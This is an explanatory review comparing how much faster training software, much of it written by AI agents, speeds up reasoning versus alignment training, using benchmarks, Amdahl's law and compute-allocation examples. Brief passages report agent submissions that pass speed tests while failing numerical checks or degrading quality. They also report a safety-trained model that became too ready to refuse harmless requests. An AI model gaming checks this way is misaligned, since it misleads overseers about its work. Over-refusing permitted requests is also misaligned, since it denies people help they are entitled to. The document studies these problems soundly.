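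When Tian and colleagues reran their automatic checks on 1,212 stored runs, the checks rejected 400 (33%). Most of these were ordinary failures, so the 33% is not a rate of cheating. In 352 cases, the run had crashed, run out of memory or otherwise failed to complete properly. Another 41 failed the numerical checks, and seven lacked the data needed to verify them. The most worrying are the 39 runs (3.2%) that passed every check except the numerical one, because a test of speed alone would have accepted them.

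Random variation can produce false speed-ups even when the agent makes no mistake. On dedicated machines, step times in repeated runs differed by 0.1% or less, but on shared machines they differed by more than 6%. A fixed threshold of 2% would accept random differences as speed-ups on the shared machines and reject real gains of 1% on the dedicated ones. InfraRSI therefore bases each system's threshold on the variation on that system.

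The numerical checks could pass a change that harms training, since the default rule lets the average loss differ by 3% over a test of a few dozen updates. When Tian and colleagues varied this limit on the 9-billion-parameter model, the final speed-up was 1.70× with a limit of 0.1% and 1.75× with a limit of 50%, so most of the gain didn't depend on tolerating a different loss. But such a short test can't show whether a model would be equally good after weeks of training.

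In *RSIBench-Infra*, Qwen's version of supervised fine-tuning ran at 1.25 times the original speed but got no credit because it failed the quality check. Seed changed a speech model by removing a step that discourages repetition. The speech stayed intelligible enough to pass the automatic test, but the reviewer rejected the change. Three of the four submissions that failed a quality check were for training tasks, although training tasks accounted for only a fifth of all submissions.

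Another easy way to save time in reinforcement learning is to make the policy write shorter answers. Wu and colleagues guard against this by recording the number of answers, tokens and updates. A small reduction in length would still be hard to tell from chance, because each run generates new text and answer length varies even between runs that don't use this shortcut.

### Kernels, small scripts and developers' own accounts

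The largest speed-ups come from narrow tasks. *CUDA Agent* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to write GPU kernels. On KernelBench, a set of kernel-writing problems, its kernels consistently ran faster than those from PyTorch's standard compiler. The paper also cites a warning about such results. A kernel from an earlier paper, with a claimed speed-up of 150×, was three times slower than the original when someone timed it.

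Anthropic asks every new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible while still passing the correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4×. A third party's summary of the company's system card, *Claude Mythos Preview*, also lists a speed-up of 399× on a kernel task. Anthropic reported these figures itself, from internal tests.

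Anthropic warns against reading the 52× as a speed-up of real training, because the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. If the amount of computation stays the same, a program can become 52 times as fast only if it originally used less than 2% of what the hardware can do. None of the training tasks in *RSIBench-Infra* left room for a speed-up of more than 2.7×. The rise from 3× to 52× on a fixed task is better evidence of how quickly the models improved than of how much time they would save in production.

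Developers have published less about agents working on reinforcement learning systems in use. *TIDE* (2026), which describes a system for on-policy reinforcement learning, discloses that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code implemented parts of the system but doesn't give a figure for how much the agent contributed to its speed. *PithTrain* (2026) describes a compact training framework designed so that coding agents can work on it efficiently. The framework can serve as the learner in slime, the reinforcement learning framework behind GLM-5, and the paper reports speeds competitive with those of production frameworks. People designed this system too, and its speed doesn't measure what agents added.

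Anthropic also describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster, and Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that caused the crashes. It confirmed a fix in about two hours, where a person would normally have needed two or three days. Anthropic doesn't say what kind of training the jobs were doing. A repair like this saves a lot of time without making individual training steps faster, so speed benchmarks don't measure it.

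No developer appears to have published a measured speed-up that an agent achieved in a production reinforcement learning run. Companies have commercial reasons to keep such results private, so the absence of reports is weak evidence that agents haven't achieved any.

### Why a large gain shrinks in a full run

A faster component saves only the time that the component used to take. If a part takes a share $f$ of the total time and becomes $s$ times as fast, then the whole run speeds up by

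$$\text{overall speed-up}=\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

This rule is called Amdahl's law. The table applies it to the mathematics run in *RollPacker*, using speed-ups that agents achieved elsewhere and assuming that one attention kernel accounts for a fifth of the update. The combinations are illustrative, since nobody has tested them.

| Faster part | Share of the step | Speed-up of the part | Speed-up of the step |
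|---|---|---|---|
| One attention kernel | 4.6% | 2× | 1.02× |
| The same kernel | 4.6% | 399× | 1.05× |
| The whole update | 23% | 1.83× | 1.12× |
| Generation | 72% | 1.33× | 1.22× |
| Generation and the whole update | 95% | 1.33× and 1.83× | 1.39× |

Making the kernel 399 times as fast instead of twice as fast makes the step only about 2.5% faster, far less than a modest speedup in generation would.

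The formula assumes that the parts run one after another. In an asynchronous run they overlap, so only speeding up the slower stage helps. The learner in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* spent most of its time waiting for rollouts, so speeding it up would not have shortened the run unless the developer moved some of its GPUs to generation.

A kernel's test conditions can also differ from those of a real run. An agent may tune a kernel for one batch size, but the number of answers in progress changes during generation. Each step of a real run also includes copying weights and waiting for tools, which a kernel test leaves out.

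The time people spend on experiments also limits how much faster a project can go. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review of that code became a bottleneck. Faster training steps shorten only part of a project if people still have to check the changes, inspect the results and decide what to train next.

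## Which kind of training gains more from faster software

Faster software can shorten a training step a lot and a research project only a little. Which kind of training gains more therefore depends on what one measures, and there are at least four candidates:

1. Time per step: how much sooner one round of generating, scoring and learning ends.
2. Time per run: how much sooner the policy reaches a given quality. A run also includes loading the model and testing checkpoints, and it may need extra steps if the faster software trains on stale answers.
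3. Time per research project: how much sooner a team gets from a question to a model it trusts. This includes writing rules, collecting labels and studying the results.
4. Total training in the field: how much training of each kind developers do once it costs less.

Alignment training could match reasoning training on the first measure and still fall behind on the others.

### From a faster step to a faster project

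Set the old time to 1. A part that takes a share $f_i$ of that time and becomes $k_i$ times as fast now takes $f_i/k_i$, which saves $f_i(1-1/k_i)$. Subtracting the savings of all parts gives the new time, so

$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{1}{1-\sum_i f_i\left(1-\frac{1}{k_i}\right)}$$

This is Amdahl's law for several parts, and it still assumes that the parts run one after another. The law also applies to a whole project, where $f$ is training's share of the project's time and $k$ is the speed-up of training.

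These numbers are illustrative. If generation takes 80% of the time in a reasoning step and 45% in a preference step with short answers, and an agent makes generation twice as fast, the reasoning step takes 40% less time (0.8 × 0.5) and the preference step 22.5% less (0.45 × 0.5). Training takes up 60% of the reasoning project but only 30% of the alignment projects, where people spend more time on rules, labels and checks. The third row is a safety run in which the policy reasons at length before it answers.

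| Training | Generation's share of the step | Speed-up of the step | Training's share of the project | Speed-up of the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 80% | 1.67× | 60% | 1.32× |
| Preference, short answers | 45% | 1.29× | 30% | 1.07× |
| Safety, long answers | 80% | 1.67× | 30% | 1.14× |

The safety run gains as much per step as the reasoning run, but the safety project saves only 12% of its total time, while the reasoning project saves 24%. Even if training took no time, the reasoning project would be at most 2.5 times as fast and the alignment projects at most 1.43 times as fast.

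The contrast between 80% and 45% is less consistent in measured step times. In *RollPacker*'s runs, which used the same policy and GPUs, doubling the speed of generation would speed up training 1.55× with an AI judge and 1.56× on mathematics. With the step times of Noukhovitch and colleagues, the speedup would be 1.24× for the chatbot and 1.32× for mathematics. It would be 1.83× for the 32-billion-parameter mathematics run of He and colleagues, where generation took 91% of the time. These figures come from applying the formula to measured shares, and nobody has tested them. They differ more between the three mathematics runs than between mathematics and alignment within the same study.

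In one measured case, the same improvement helped some training runs more than others. *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (2026) describes extra weights that speed up generation. The team trained these weights once, froze them, and used them to generate rollouts for four specialist models. Training became up to 40% faster, mainly for the mathematics and code specialists. The specialists in tool use and web search gained less because they spent most of their time waiting for tools. Detailed results are planned for a later version of the paper.

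All four specialists were trained for reasoning, so the difference between reasoning and alignment training cannot explain their unequal gains. Preference training on ordinary conversations might therefore gain as much as training on mathematics, and safety training that teaches an agent to respect its permissions might gain as little as training on web search.

The speedup also depends on model size. On single-turn reasoning, the training system in *ReFlow* (2026) was 1.56 to 2.06 times as fast as competing systems with an 8-billion-parameter policy, but only 1.19 to 1.57 times as fast with 32 billion parameters. On multi-turn coding tasks, it was 1.07 to 1.92 times as fast. A fair comparison between training purposes therefore requires models of the same size.

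A whole run can also speed up by less than each step does. If staleness means the policy needs 10% more steps, a 1.67× speed-up per step becomes 1.52× for the run.

### How much of an alignment project is training?

No developer appears to have published what share of the time in a reasoning or alignment project goes to training, but an August 2026 study from Anthropic's fellowship programme allows a rough estimate. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten alignment failures to fix, such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, a total of up to 240 agent-hours. They produced about 150 scored methods, each of which took roughly half an hour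 to train on one GPU.

That makes 75 hours of training, or 31% of the agents' time. Doubling the training speed would speed up the project by about 1.19×. The estimate is rough because agents could stop early when their scores levelled off, which would raise training's share. Training would probably take up a smaller share of a project run by people, who think and write more slowly than agents.

Very little of this training was reinforcement learning. Of 1,601 proposed methods, 56% used supervised fine-tuning and 28% used preference optimization, such as DPO. Chen and colleagues attribute the rarity of reinforcement learning to the limit of one GPU and 30 minutes per method. But 74% of the methods trained on text that the target model had generated. One human researcher's proposal for reducing deception mostly involves generating text and needs only a few minutes of weight updates. A faster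 inference engine would therefore help this kind of alignment work even without the reinforcement learning loop.

Faster software would also save little time in other small studies. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports GRPO runs of 15 to 40 minutes, with at most 300 steps and answers of at most 256 tokens. These runs investigate how harmful behaviour develops, so they are safety research but not safety training. Doubling their speed would save at most 20 minutes per run, which matters to an agent that tries hundreds of ideas but hardly to a person who then spends a day reading transcripts. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), each DPO run took roughly 20 GPU-hours, including the evaluation. Faster rollout software would speed up only the evaluation, because DPO uses no live rollouts.

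The formula also overstates the gain when a team analyses one experiment while the next is running. In *Athanor*, a system described by Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), agents start training jobs in the background and run several at once. Faster training shortens such a project only if the agents would otherwise wait for results.

### Where the saved compute goes

Developers can use faster software to finish training sooner or to train more. Wu and colleagues describe the second use, writing that faster rollouts and updates allow more iterations within the same compute budget. If developers train more, the effect on the field depends on how they divide the extra training between reasoning and alignment.

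Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and spends 90 on reasoning training and 10 on alignment training. New software doubles the work that each unit can do. The table measures work by the units of compute it would have required with the old software, and all its numbers are illustrative.

| Choice | Reasoning | Alignment | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the speed-up | 90 | 10 | 9 to 1 | 80 |
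| Keep the same split of hardware | 180 | 20 | 9 to 1 | 160 |
| Give all the savings to reasoning | 190 | 10 | 19 to 1 | 180 |
| Give all the savings to alignment | 90 | 110 | 0.8 to 1 | −20 |

With the same split, the ratio of reasoning to alignment training stays at 9 to 1, but the gap widens from 80 units to 160. Whether this makes models safer depends on how much alignment training they need. Doubling alignment training from 10 units to 20 would meet a fixed need of 15, but if the need grew in proportion to reasoning training, the larger amount would be no closer to meeting it than before.

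The developer's decision about how to use the savings matters more here than the unequal speed-ups. With the 1.67× and 1.29× speed-ups from the worked example and an unchanged split, reasoning would get 150 units of work and alignment 12.9, a ratio of 11.6 to 1. Giving all the savings to one side would change the ratio much more.

Writers on technology policy call this kind of choice differential technological development. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) defines it as the idea that humanity should hold back dangerous technologies and accelerate those that increase safety, and traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A textbook chapter, *Safety and General Capabilities*, applies the idea to AI research. It warns that safety research can accidentally speed up AI capabilities and advises researchers to aim for work that advances safety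 more than capabilities.

Faster shared training software fits this advice badly because it speeds up both reasoning and alignment training. It favours safety only if alignment training gains more from it or developers give alignment more of the savings. Even equal gains could leave less time for work that computers can't speed up. Reflection, for instance, collected new human judgments every two weeks. The company could fit in 13 such rounds if a new level of reasoning ability took six months to train, but only six rounds if it took three months.

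### What agents are asked to improve

Agents can widen or narrow the gap, depending on the work people give them. In *PostTrainBench*, an agent gets a small base model, one GPU and ten hours to raise the model's score on one of seven tests. Five cover mathematics, science, code and function calling (writing correct commands for software tools). The other two cover creative writing and health advice, and none of the seven measures whether a model follows safety rules.

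The best published scores have risen quickly. The highest weighted average in the original paper was 23.2%, from Claude Opus 4.6. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 36.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0% for its own team of agents. The developers' official versions of the same base models average 51.1%. The table, calculated from the published scores, shows how much of the gap between the base model and the official version *TrainExplorer*'s agents closed on each test.

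| Test | Scorer | Base model | Trained by agents | Official version | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (BFCL) | program | 1.5 | 92.0 | 85.0 | 108% |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | program | 20.4 | 78.5 | 87.0 | 87% |
| Science (GPQA) | program | 8.5 | 31.8 | 36.2 | 84% |
| Code (HumanEval) | program | 12.8 | 59.0 | 71.5 | 79% |
| Health advice | AI judge | 9.5 | 30.9 | 43.3 | 63% |
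| Creative writing | AI judge | 1.3 | 34.7 | 70.2 | 49% |
| Contest maths (AIME 2025) | program | 1.7 | 11.4 | 29.2 | 35% |

The agents closed less of the gap on the two judged tests than on most of the checkable ones, but they closed the least on contest mathematics, which a program can check exactly. The difficulty of the subject seems to matter at least as much as the type of scorer.

The agents in the original paper all relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, and any reinforcement learning they did was for reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added GRPO in a third of its tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 in 3%, always with a simple check for correct answers. The only attempt at preference training was one use of DPO for creative writing. The rules may partly explain this. Agents could train only the supplied model, so they could not build a reward model, and they could use the paid AI judge only to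 run the supplied evaluation script.

Newer projects include some safety work. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, built 281 tasks that teach agents to do post-training. About 41 of these (14.6%) cover safety, the second-largest of the ten subjects. However, the team removed tasks on which an AI judge's verdicts varied widely from one attempt to the next, which probably excluded some of the more open-ended questions about behaviour. The team tested the trained agents on *PostTrainBench*, so the published scores don't show whether the agents got better at safety training.

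Other groups build agents specifically for alignment. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether AI can speed up alignment research as much as it already helps with building new models. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce sycophancy, political bias and certain jailbreaks with little human help.

Chen and colleagues ran the broadest test so far, in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 trained models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved the model on a safety test that the agents had never seen. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and human researchers closed 20%. This comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' figure is the best of many attempts.

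Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to production, in which Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Its best attempt used around 2,400 examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. If so little data can achieve most of what full alignment training does, faster training software saves little in this kind of project. But the score comes from simulated conversations with an automated auditor, and the researchers did not test whether such improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

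More experiments don't always produce a better model, for alignment or for reasoning. In a week-long attempt to fix ten failures at once in a 72-billion-parameter model, the agents found their best version 80 hours before the end, and none of their next 112 submissions beat it. In *PostTrainBench*, Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five of its ten hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving until the end. Once an agent has run out of good ideas, faster software only helps it reach the same result sooner.

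### The case for equal gains

The evidence on shared software suggests a three-premise argument that reasoning training and alignment training gain equally from faster software, though nobody appears to have published it.

1. Both kinds of training run the same code. This is largely true of OpenRLHF and veRL. But runs can share code and still spend their time differently. The four specialists with faster generation did, and they gained unequal amounts.
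2. Their answers are becoming similar in length, because models now reason before replying to ordinary requests too. *Rufus-Air*'s equal token limits for reasoning and preference training support this, though its average answer lengths may still have differed. No one has published enough about large safety runs to tell.
3. Scoring doesn't slow alignment down. In *RollPacker*'s runs, the AI judge took about as small a share of the step as the mathematics checker did. With a judge that runs on a slow paid service, the premise fails.

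If all three premises hold, a step of alignment training gains about as much from faster software as a step of reasoning training. The conclusion doesn't extend to whole projects, because the premises don't cover the work people do between runs.

### The case that reasoning gains more

One argument that reasoning training gains more is that its answers are longer. *psRL* (2026) states that earlier work on speeding up RLHF and agent training has focused overwhelmingly on generating rollouts. Long answers make generation a larger share of each training step, so this work helps most where answers are longest. But a safety run with long written reasoning would also gain, and a reasoning run that waits for slow tools would gain less.

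A second premise is that automatic scoring lets reasoning researchers turn faster runs into faster progress. A program can check a mathematics model's answers as soon as training ends, while a team that changes a safety rule may need new human labels. Chen and colleagues raise the related concern that alignment may progress more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get.

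Their own agents got fast automatic feedback on alignment, but only because they worked on failures that existing tests can measure. Such tests can also reward the wrong behaviour. In a run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the submission with the highest safety score, 48.0, became too ready to refuse harmless requests. The best submission that passed all the checks scored 21.6. The team had anticipated this problem and measured refusals separately. Harder failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and observing them could take many long runs. Faster generation would shorten those runs, which partly reverses the argument for such failures.

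The third premise is that reasoning has larger training budgets. A developer that uses ten times as many GPU-hours on reasoning as on alignment saves ten times as many from the same speed-up, so it has more reason to tune the software for reasoning first. But a larger budget doesn't in itself make each training step gain more. The published figures also don't establish how large the difference in budgets is.

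For whole projects, the argument depends most on the premise about scoring. Even a safety run that gained as much per step from faster software as a mathematics run would fall behind if people had to spend a week judging its results.

### The case that alignment gains more

The opposite view also has no prominent defender, but two arguments support it.

Small teams may gain most from ready-made tools. A large company can pay engineers to speed up its software, while a small safety group may have to abandon an experiment. Zhou and colleagues argue that the main obstacle for AI researchers is shifting from coming up with ideas to running and checking experiments. Their system gave four Claude Opus 5.5 agents working code based on veRL and services that handled failed jobs and evaluations. In 104 hours, and for about $12,000, the agents trained a 4-billion-parameter base model to an average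 of 67.3 on six tests, compared with 66.5 for the developer's official version.

Such tools could let alignment researchers run new kinds of experiment, which is a larger change than saving a few minutes per run. Chen and colleagues' agents mostly avoided reinforcement learning because it did not fit into half an hour on one GPU. The small GRPO runs took 15 to 40 minutes, close to that limit, though they needed an extra GPU for the AI judge. Doubling the speed would bring all of them under 30 minutes. The agents could then try reinforcement learning on behaviour that they now address only with fixed examples.

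But small teams working on capabilities can use the same tools. *Athanor*'s agents were trying to make a model more capable across several subjects, and they rarely checked whether the answers in their training data were correct. These tools give alignment an advantage only if alignment researchers lack them more often than capabilities researchers do, or make more use of them.

The other argument is that faster training could let safety teams complete more rounds of training and checking for failures before a release. If each round takes two days of training and five days of checking, a team with eight weeks can complete eight rounds. Doubling the speed of training would raise that to nine, while doubling the speed of checking instead would raise it to 12.

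Some of that checking also depends on text-generation software. In their week-long runs, Chen and colleagues tested every submission in 548 adversarial conversations. A faster inference engine would shorten the target model's part of these conversations, but not the time people spend reading the results or deciding what counts as harm. The argument is therefore strongest for teams that can trust an automated evaluation.

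### The missing experiment

No published study appears to measure how much an AI agent sped up a preference or safety training run. The training tasks in Wu and colleagues' benchmark all use mathematics, and the alignment agents in Chen and colleagues' study tried to improve models rather than training software. A direct comparison would need five steps.

1. Take one policy that reasons before it answers and prepare four training tasks: mathematics with a verifier, helpfulness with a reward model, safety with short answers, and safety with long written reasoning. The two safety tasks use the same AI judge.
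2. Give one group of agents eight hours to speed up the software for the mathematics task, and another group the same time with the long safety task. Then run the original software and the best version from each group on all four tasks.
3. Measure the time for generation, scoring, learning and weight synchronization separately, on the same dedicated GPUs and with three repetitions.
4. Train each model to a fixed level of quality, using an evaluation that played no part in its reward. For safety, this takes a large set of prompts. Telling a 1% rate of harmful answers from a 2% rate requires about 2,300 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.
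5. Record the hours that people and agents spend preparing each task and checking its results, so that the comparison covers whole projects as well as steps.

The design needs 36 training runs. If each took 200 steps at the pace of Wu and colleagues' text GRPO task, the total would be about 10,000 GPU-hours before any speed-up, not counting the agents' own experiments. That is about 0.14% of the GPU-hours in Beam's four-week campaign, so a large developer could easily provide the compute.

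If the mathematics group's software sped up the long safety task as much as the mathematics task, the argument from shared code would hold for that step. If the safety group's software did much better on the safety task, alignment researchers would have a reason to have agents work on their own training runs instead of waiting for improvements made for mathematics.
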